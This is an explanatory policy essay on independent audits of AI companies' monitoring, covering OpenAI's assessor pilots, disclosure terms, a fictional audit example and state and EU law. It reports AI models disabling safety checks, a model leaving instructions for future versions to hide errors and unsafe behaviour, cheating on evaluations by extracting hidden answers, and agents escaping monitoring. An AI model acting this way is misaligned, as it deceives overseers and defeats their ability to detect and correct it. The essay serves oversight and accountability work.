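On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The four organizations do very different work, most of which isn't about monitoring.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess the four claims about subversion. It will write one report on whether training rewarded subversion and another on the remaining three claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, their access includes the relevant code and data, records of training runs with the rewards and any available reasoning, and intermediate versions of models. If a model switched off a safety check during training and still earned a high reward, Apollo could find that run and question later versions of the model to see whether the behavior persisted.

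An outsider who has only the finished model can't do this. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that has studied whether models resist shutdown, similarly argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that without the training records, nobody outside the company can tell whether it trained a model specifically to do well on a shutdown test.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so an attempt at subversion the week before a period starts could fall outside the assessment. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

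Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. It will get access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, along with their unedited reasoning, many older transcripts and some safety case documents. It can also run some of its own tests. This work bears on monitoring only indirectly, in that if OpenAI's tests don't cover some kind of deception, the company may not know that it needs a monitor for it.

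METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Under OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run. The results could give a rough estimate of the share of real misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors detect. If METR found 30 harmful transcripts and the monitors had flagged 21 of them, the estimate would be 70%. That would probably be too high, because METR and the monitors might both miss the same subtle cases.

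METR's second assessment is about monitoring, but OpenAI and METR had agreed on it only "preliminarily" when OpenAI made its announcement. None of the other three organisations is focusing mainly on monitoring, although Apollo's fourth claim concerns detection. OpenAI may be able to use all four pilots to support its commitments under the Accord, but much of the monitoring falls outside the firm agreements.

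Goodfire will help OpenAI follow its training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, which is closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer | Four months, six people | Relevant code, data, training records, intermediate models and flagged behaviour | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
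| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| METR, alignment | Misbehaviour in the largest training run | By phase; the first covers one run | Intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general offer of discussions with the responsible staff |
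| METR, monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Only preliminarily agreed | To follow from the final agreement | To follow from the final agreement |
| Goodfire | Computations inside models during training | No stated end | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

### Employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's November announcement cites the Accord but not this pledge. The Accord requires much less access, because an outsider could assess a company's monitoring without seeing most of what an employee sees.

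Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before, contrasted employee-level access with being "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an overpromise that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

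A limited task isn't a fault in itself, since financial auditors are hired for specific jobs too. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. That is a reasonable answer for Apollo's first claim, because Apollo needs the training records far more than the staff's chat messages to find out whether training rewarded subversion.

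It is a weaker answer for the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. An engineer who sees an agent do something strange may mention it to a colleague on Slack and never file a report. If the monitor also missed the incident, those messages could be the only evidence that anyone noticed. Apollo can't ask about an incident it has never heard of, and it can interview only the employees OpenAI selected.

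Companies legitimately worry that evaluators could take valuable secrets to competitors. METR, for example, works with several rival companies. Having assessors use company devices that never leave the building reduces this risk, though assessors can still remember what they read. But the same precautions would protect a read-only copy of selected Slack channels, such as those where staff discuss agents' behaviour.

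OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Assessors and companies do have some earlier work to build on. Transluce will use AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, to document the conditions it works under, and Constantin reported that OpenAI published its own principles for assessors in September. In October, METR described the code and infrastructure access it would ideally have as "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This is a sensible definition of employee-like access, because even employees don't see everything.

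The lack of a standard may explain why the four organisations got such different terms, but not why they all got less than Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. By December 2026, OpenAI had not kept the pledge, although Apollo and METR should see much more of how it trains its models than testers did in 2025. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the four organisations as credible partners, considers the work valuable, notes that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange it, and hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman described.

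### The other companies that signed the Accord

Anthropic appears to have come closer to meeting its own pledge, because six METR researchers have what press reports call employee-level access there. Accenture is also due to place evaluators inside the company. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, it prompted concern that the leading companies were getting close to having AI build its successors without people. The assessment deals with the pace of development, so readers can learn little from it about Anthropic's monitoring.

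Dario Amodei followed his September essay on pacing AI development with *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. Mowshowitz reports that the second essay lists five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards them. Such steps can show that a proposed law is practical, but the company can reverse them.

Google and Meta shared models and internal information for METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR's published results don't cover xAI or Nvidia, but either could have joined the pilot and then withdrawn, since companies could leave silently. xAI has given METR access to models for other work.

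### Were any of these audits?

An audit needs criteria set before the auditor looks at the evidence. By that test, none of the finished engagements was an audit. METR's Frontier Risk Report had a clear question and a sensible way to organise the answer, but METR had not said beforehand how much risk would count as a failure. The Hugging Face team investigated what had happened and why. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring looked for weaknesses, and the public summary gives no standard that the monitoring passed or failed.

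Apollo's pilot comes closest to an audit and has most of the parts of one. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out its four claims on 1 October, more than six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot. Apollo will compare evidence with those claims and publish its conclusions.

In October, the fourth claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but in November the wording changed to "would be detectable". Only the October version requires the monitoring to work. Apollo should decide which version it is testing, and how many misses it will accept, before it opens the logs.

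The four claims may also all remain true even if a model attempts subversion during training. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This looks a lot like subversion, but it doesn't contradict the claim about internal use because it happened in training. It would contradict the claim about training only if the training had encouraged it. Apollo could close this gap by extending the third claim, which covers internal use, to cover training as well.

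The timing gives Apollo a chance to make such changes. Its four months would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest, counting from the day of the announcement. By then OpenAI should have minimum standards for its internal controls, which the Accord's timetable requires by 31 January. Apollo could use them as additional criteria for its second report.

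## How much of an audit can be made public?

The public got only a broad summary of METR and Redwood Research's 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring. Some details have to stay private, because a full account of how to get past a monitor would help someone do it. But a company can also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result.

An audit report contains a conclusion, such as "the monitoring was effective except for one tool", along with the evidence for it and a description of the method. A good reason to keep one of these private may not apply to the others.

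### Reasons to withhold

Publishing some details would weaken the monitoring. METR and Redwood found two settings at OpenAI that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA. If they had named those settings while they still worked, any agent with a web browser could have looked them up, and later models might have learned them from their training data. An auditor also has to keep its planted attacks and the monitor's threshold secret.

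These details are part of the method and the evidence, and the conclusion could be published without them. Readers of The Straits Times learned that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, but not how they could have done it.

Publishing even the conclusion of an audit can be dangerous for a short time. If an auditor announces that nobody monitors a company's research tools, an intruder with a stolen employee account learns where they are less likely to be noticed. This is a reason to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault, but not to keep the conclusion secret permanently.

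Security researchers have a similar arrangement with software makers. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as it stood in April 2023, OpenAI asks outsiders who find security flaws to keep the details confidential until it authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI also lists disclosure periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. Such periods need a fixed end, because if publication requires the company's permission, the company can delay it indefinitely. An auditor could instead publish on a set date and, if the fault is still there, report only that the company has a serious unrepaired weakness.

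Much of the evidence also contains trade secrets. A rival could learn from a company's code, its training data and the instructions it gives its monitor. Even the number of agent runs could give a rival some idea of how much computing the company uses for its own research. But a rival would gain almost nothing from knowing that the monitor flags 84% of planted attacks, so trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding an audit's conclusions.

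OpenAI has nevertheless obtained wider terms than that. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its pilot includes at least one. OpenAI has a commercial interest in not revealing what an unreleased model can do. But such a model may also have the most dangerous permissions, and Transluce could publish a reassuring report on the released models without mentioning the one that worried it most. Disclosing only that an unreleased model did worse would tell competitors very little.

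Raw records should stay private because transcripts can contain customers' medical questions and interview notes can contain complaints about managers. Statistics calculated from those records usually don't identify anyone, unless the group is very small. If only one person reviews flags at night, a figure for the night shift describes that person's work, so the auditor should combine the night and day figures.

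Fear of lawsuits is different because it gives a company a reason to hide the audit's conclusion. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawyer defending such a case would not want an auditor to announce, for example, that the company's monitor misses half of all sabotage.

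Avoiding legal liability deserves the least weight as a reason for secrecy, because it protects the company from the consequences of its own failures. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since a court can often order a company to hand over an unpublished report. Still, a company has a reason to commission a shallower audit if every candid finding can become evidence against it. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the details of a disputed incident while the case continues, but still publish whether the monitoring met the criteria.

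### Opinions, restricted reports and digests

An auditor's report on a listed company's accounts is short, and most of its wording is standard. The auditor's working papers stay private. Readers can accept this because they can look up the accounting rules and the procedures that the auditor had to follow.

US auditors must describe any critical audit matters, which are material issues that required especially difficult judgement. British auditors of listed companies publish the materiality threshold they used. An auditor of monitoring should do both, and would also have to publish the criteria it used, because readers have no accepted standard to look up.

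A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and any failures they found. A cloud provider shows it to customers who know how to read it, usually under a confidentiality agreement. For everyone else, the provider can commission a SOC 3 report, which contains the accountant's opinion and a brief description of the system but leaves out the tests and their results.

An accountant can give a clean opinion despite finding minor failures. A provider with eleven failed tests and a provider with none could therefore publish SOC 3 reports that look the same. The restricted report is a better model for reports to AI companies' business customers. A hospital deciding whether to let AI agents work on its records could first read the test results in confidence.

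Regulators sometimes receive everything and publish only a summary. When the PCAOB inspects an audit firm, it publishes descriptions of the deficient audits it found without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them satisfactorily, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems. The same rule would suit faults in AI monitoring, though with a deadline of weeks rather than a year.

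The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had a problem similar to the one planted attacks pose. It oversees mock raids on nuclear power plants to test the guards, and publicly reports how often the attackers succeeded, but not how.

### The terms assessors have accepted

No regulator receives the full reports of the outside assessors who have worked with AI companies, so what the public learns depends on each assessor's contract with the company.

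| Engagement | The company's power over the public text | What the assessor may say about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Could redact its own non-public information, but not veto the report | METR chose which redactions to mention |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | METR described the approval terms |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring review | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | The assessors couldn't independently disclose redactions |
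| Apollo's pilot | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information and bars results on internal-only models | Transluce may report refused access and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

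For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its own secrets could appear in the public version. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

METR also stated near the top of the report that, apart from what it noted there, the redactions had left out nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because METR could have qualified it, as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion. But METR decided what counted as important and set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

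A month later, METR had weaker rights when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

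METR and Redwood's summer review came closest to an audit of monitoring, but it had the worst terms on redactions. In some previous evaluations, assessors could disclose that a company had removed something. In this review they couldn't, so readers can't tell how much the public summary leaves out. Both organisations said publicly that they expected more transparency in future.

Apollo secured better terms in November. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo's main protection is that OpenAI can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

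That rule will be hard to apply when a transcript is both embarrassing and confidential. Suppose an agent switched off a safety check while editing secret code. OpenAI could honestly ask Apollo to remove the transcript because it is confidential, and readers would have to take Apollo's word for what the agent did. Apollo could at least say that it has evidence it can't show.

Apollo also needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation (an attestation) or its own evidence to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. Apollo can look for a gap in the logs and publish what it finds. If the logs are inconclusive and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will then know that the question remains open, but not whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI refused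 to avoid embarrassment.

Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learned informally. The process should set a deadline for replies, so that a company can't leave a request unanswered instead of refusing it. For example, if OpenAI hasn't replied within two weeks, an assessor such as Apollo could treat that as a refusal.

OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication too. If the two disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives or to the board's safety committee, which will have the complete report and can judge whether the redaction is fair. METR hadn't settled the terms of its next monitoring assessment in November, so it could still ask for at least the terms Apollo and Transluce had obtained.

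### The right to describe limits

Suppose two auditors each publish the sentence "We found no material weakness in the company's monitoring." One planted 600 attacks of its own design over six months and examined every internal tool. The other planted 60 attacks that the company had suggested, had no access to unreleased models, and left two minor failures out of its report at the company's request. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell these audits apart. If both auditors may list the limits of their audits, the difference is obvious, and neither company has to reveal any secrets.

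If an auditor is free to report refusals and reports none, readers can reasonably assume that the company refused nothing important, but they can't assume this if the contract forbids the auditor from mentioning refusals. Apollo Research calls the freedom to report them "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much omitting one detail, such as how cheating was scored, can matter. METR tried to estimate how long software tasks could be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before the model failed more than half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

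METR published all three figures and stated that none was a robust measurement. A summary that gave any one of them without explanation would have been accurate but very misleading. In its playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI similarly says that the most useful reports specify the claim a test was designed to examine as well as the result.

An auditor should be specific about the limits of the audit, because a sentence like "The company withheld some information for security reasons" could appear in almost any report. If the auditor instead writes "The company refused access to one of its four agent systems", customers who use that system learn that nobody outside the company has checked it.

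### A one-page public summary

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports have a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summarised or redacted version.

In a fictional example, the auditor Wexcombe examines the company Larkfield's monitoring of its internal agents from January to June. Wexcombe plants 400 harmful runs, 100 of each of four kinds. The monitor flags 96 of the runs that misuse a password, 93 that change another team's files, 90 that try to copy model weights and 57 that sabotage research.

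The public page opens with Wexcombe's conclusion: "In our opinion, Larkfield's monitoring of its internal agents met the criteria below from January to June, with two exceptions." The table shows the rest of the page and what Wexcombe leaves out.

| Item | Text on the public page | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor and fees | Larkfield's board committee chose Wexcombe and paid it $1.2 million. Wexcombe has no other business with Larkfield. | Publishable | Readers need this to judge independence, and US-listed companies already publish their audit fees |
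| Criteria | At least 95% of runs reach the monitor. It flags at least 80% of each kind of planted attack. A person reads at least 90% of flags within four hours. | Publishable | "Met the criteria" means nothing without them |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June. Larkfield replaced the monitor in March, and Wexcombe tested both versions. | Publishable | Readers can tell when the findings go out of date |
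| Share of activity covered | 95 to 99% of internal agent runs | In ranges | The underlying counts would reveal the scale of Larkfield's research |
| Tests run | Wexcombe designed 400 harmful runs of four kinds and spread them over the six months. | Publishable | The number of tests doesn't help anyone evade them |
| Planted transcripts, the monitor's instructions and its threshold | Nothing | Board and regulator only | They would help agents evade the monitor and spoil the next audit |
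| Results | The monitor flagged 80 to 99% of three kinds of attack and 45 to 70% of the fourth. People read over 90% of flags in time. | In ranges | Readers see the failure, but attackers don't get exact odds |
| Which kind of attack the monitor missed most | Nothing until a retest in September | Board and regulator only | It would show an attacker what to try |
| Exceptions | Detection of one kind of attack fell below 80%. One tool sent no transcripts to the monitor for six days in May; Wexcombe has confirmed the repair. | Publishable | Customers need to know, and a repaired gap is no use to an attacker |
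| Redactions and refusals | Larkfield requested five redactions, three for security and two for personal data. None affects our conclusion. It refused access to staff chat messages, so we may have missed incidents that employees discussed only there. | Publishable | The number and grounds give away no secret |
| The company's response | Larkfield accepts both exceptions and promises a better monitor by 31 August. Wexcombe hasn't tested it. | Publishable | Larkfield can put its case, and readers can check whether it meets the date |

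If Wexcombe had published only the average for all 400 attacks, which is 84%, Larkfield would have appeared to pass the 80% test.

Ranges can hide a failure too. If Wexcombe had published "55 to 97%" for all four kinds, readers couldn't have told how many had passed. A range should therefore not extend across the pass mark.

An auditor should also explain why it gives a range instead of an exact figure. METR gave a range for OpenAI's coverage because it could only estimate that coverage. Wexcombe's ranges are partly deliberate, but readers lose less information than it may appear. With 57 detections in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67%, so the exact figure would add very little to "45 to 70%".

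An attacker could still guess which of the four kinds of attack the monitor often misses. If the weakness were especially dangerous, Wexcombe could withhold the low range until the retest. It should still publish the exception, because otherwise Larkfield's customers would think the monitoring had passed.

### Do summaries reassure more than they inform?

Critics could object that few people would read as far as Larkfield's exceptions. The company would announce that it had completed an independent audit, newspapers would repeat the claim, and many customers would stop worrying. The company also has some influence over what the summary leaves out. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's pilots, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine.

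Even complete and accurate figures can falsely reassure people. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But it added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. If Larkfield reported that incidents had fallen from 40 to 4, almost everyone would take it as good news, even though more incidents might have gone undetected.

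No company is likely to publish a full audit report that could help an attacker, so without a public summary, the public would have only the company's own account. Even the broad summary of METR and Redwood's review was more informative than that. Without it, nobody outside would have known to question OpenAI's claim that it monitored more than 99.9% of its traffic.

The objection is convincing against a summary that contains little more than a verdict, like a SOC 3 report. It is much weaker when the auditor also publishes figures, exceptions and refusals that a journalist or another evaluator can follow up. The auditor can also report the number of incidents alongside the monitor's detection rate. A fall from 40 incidents to 4 is more believable if the monitor still catches 84% of planted attacks, although the models may be misbehaving in subtler ways that the planted attacks don't cover.

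Companies will still be tempted to advertise the verdict and leave out the rest. The audit contract could require Larkfield to mention the two exceptions whenever it cites Wexcombe's opinion in public, and allow Wexcombe to correct Larkfield if it doesn't.

Someone outside OpenAI should also compare the public summary with the full report. The board committee that will receive Transluce's full findings is meant to be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. A second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read both versions in a few days and publish a short statement on whether the summary is fair.

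## Which of these questions do laws and bills settle?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier AI company to have its monitoring audited. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The Accord's six signatories have promised to hire auditors at least a year earlier. California has passed rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. The European Union already expects outside evaluators to test many models, but not the monitoring around them.

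### What is in force, signed or only proposed

The American state laws follow a template that began with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by S.8828, follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an annual audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

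Illinois SB 315 adds an audit requirement. The state senate passed the bill 52–5 and the house passed it 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later because lawmakers postponed them.

On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The laws gave the state until January 2028 and January 2029, respectively, to set these up. Newsom then ordered officials to publish the SB 813 criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. For audits required by American law, 2027 will therefore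 mostly be a year of preparation, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that it would be "the year of the AI audit".

Newsom's order also asked for expert advice on stronger laws. The four experts included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for licensed private regulators. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, have no legal force. From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on them, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign those bills.

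In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a part of the broader Great American AI Act proposal that was made into a separate bill. OpenAI has endorsed it, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It is still a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

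Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The statement isn't binding, but the EU AI Act is. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

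### Who may audit

In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in an evaluator such as Apollo Research. The fee can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

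That last rule would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, a Goodfire investor, but not from auditing OpenAI. It is less clear whether the rule covers other business ties, such as a large consulting contract. The Act also sets no cooling-off period for staff who move between company and auditor, and it makes no one responsible for licensing or inspecting auditors.

Anthropic, one of the companies likely to face these audits, helped to shape them. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of company secrets responded to concerns from Anthropic and others. Anthropic knows more than most legislators about what an audit would involve, but it also has an interest in how demanding the audit is.

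California's AB 1405 has much stricter rules on independence. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from examining systems they helped to build and from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. Someone who had material responsibility for a company's monitoring must wait 12 months after leaving before auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law doesn't. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

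A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Checking whether a company follows its published framework would count, because SB 53 requires companies to follow theirs. METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run probably wouldn't, and neither would an audit under the Accord that tested only whether controls operate as intended. The registry may therefore leave out some of the most important work.

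SB 813 adds a more selective status for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept market-rate fees but requires them to be free of the company's control. The state must consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses, among other things, when deciding whether to suspend or remove an auditor.

The governor's experts want to turn this designation into a licence. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure. The FRONTIER Act would also license verifiers, but the verifiers would compete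 for work.

The EU's Code defines independent evaluators as people or organisations that don't depend on the company financially, operationally or for their management, and whose conclusions the company doesn't control. They need significant expertise in the risk they are testing, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. The EU has no register of such evaluators, so in practice the company decides who meets the definition, though the Commission's AI Office can question its choice.

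### What the auditor checks against

The Illinois auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, incident response and the internal use of its models. It must then follow that framework, but the Act sets no minimum for what the company has to commit to in it.

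The monitor at the fictional company Larkfield caught only 57 of 100 planted runs that sabotaged research. If Larkfield promised in its framework to catch at least 80% of each kind of planted attack, it has broken the law. If it promised only to "monitor internal agents and investigate significant alerts", the same monitoring complies. Larkfield could also lower its target after a bad result, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

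The Illinois fines give companies another reason to promise little, because Larkfield could be fined for missing an ambitious target but not for setting a modest one. It is also barred from making materially misleading statements about its framework.

Two other provisions could help the auditor. The audit report must contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, which might allow an auditor to report the 57% whatever Larkfield promised in its framework. Larkfield could reply that this requirement covers only the controls that make staff follow the framework. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If someone writes a good standard for monitoring, Larkfield will at least have to explain how it uses that standard.

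The Illinois Act gives no reason for letting companies write the content. The approach comes from SB 53, whose legislative findings emphasise building up evidence and drawing on the industry's expertise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, made the usual argument in a statement when the FRONTIER Act was introduced (Fathom, 2026). He argued that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with", so freezing perfect rules in place won't work.

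This is a good reason not to write testing methods into law, but a much weaker reason to let a company decide how much harm its monitoring may miss. Legislators could require each framework to set a target detection rate for each serious harm, and the auditor to measure the actual rate, without prescribing how the monitor works.

According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act would hold both companies and verifiers to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Companies would no longer set the standard themselves, but two verifiers could disagree about whether catching 57% of sabotage is adequate. Unless the government settles such disputes, a company could hire the more lenient verifier.

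SB 813 also relies on verifiers, who propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods when they apply for designation. The state judges these proposals, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version would have created a new standards commission, and a California State Assembly analysis describes audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither. Fathom was the bill's official source, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), so the same organisation has promoted this model in Sacramento and Washington.

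TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists a proposal to have companies' frameworks and risk assessments verified against standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. The governor's experts recommended that the state set the baseline itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An adequate audit would then test a company against the state's standards. This is the clearest definition of an adequate audit in any of the American proposals, although the state would still have to write the standards and decide how many misses to allow.

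The EU leaves much of this choice to companies too. Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then explains to the AI Office how its model meets them. The AI Office can object, so the company's decision isn't necessarily final, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate for monitoring.

### Internal use of unreleased models

Illinois includes internal deployment in the audit. A company's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively for its own work. An auditor could therefore examine the monitoring of internal agents even if the public never uses the model.

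The definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that uses a stray password to change another team's server might never come close to either threshold. If Larkfield's framework ignored such cases, the auditor would have little basis for objecting.

The company must also send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. If a model deceives the company outside a test to subvert its monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company must report it within 72 hours. But the 72 hours start only when the company has learned enough to believe an incident occurred, so a company with a poor monitor may have less to report.

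Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have to be reported under the Illinois rules. Their definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack caused either. Newsom asked his experts to consider changing California's definition to include attacks like this one.

An auditor of internal use also depends on what employees reveal. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor as a recipient. An engineer who fears being dismissed, as three OpenAI researchers were, might be safer calling the attorney general's hotline than answering the auditor's questions.

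California's definition of a covered audit isn't limited to released models, so an audit could include the monitoring of internal agents. However, no company has to commission one. The governor's experts want independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would cover all three settings in which companies need monitoring.

Newsom had also asked whether companies should have to host verifiers inside their laboratories. Neither Random Lengths News nor CalMatters lists such a requirement among the recommendations. Verification at every stage would need regular access to internal systems, which a verifier could get through scheduled visits. But those visits wouldn't necessarily give it the time or freedom to find problems that nobody had thought to show it.

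In the EU, a company's duties generally begin when it plans to put a model on the European market. According to an explanatory passage in the AI Act, these duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that only tidies up a company's research files might therefore fall outside the law, but the law might cover an agent that writes code for the company's public chatbot.

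The Code asks companies to consider risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. But the outside evaluators test the model itself. They might find that the model can disable a monitor, but they might not check whether anyone at the company would notice.

### How often audits happen and what readers see

The Illinois Act requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they qualify, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits are better than a single assessment, but the Act doesn't require a new audit when a company replaces its monitor.

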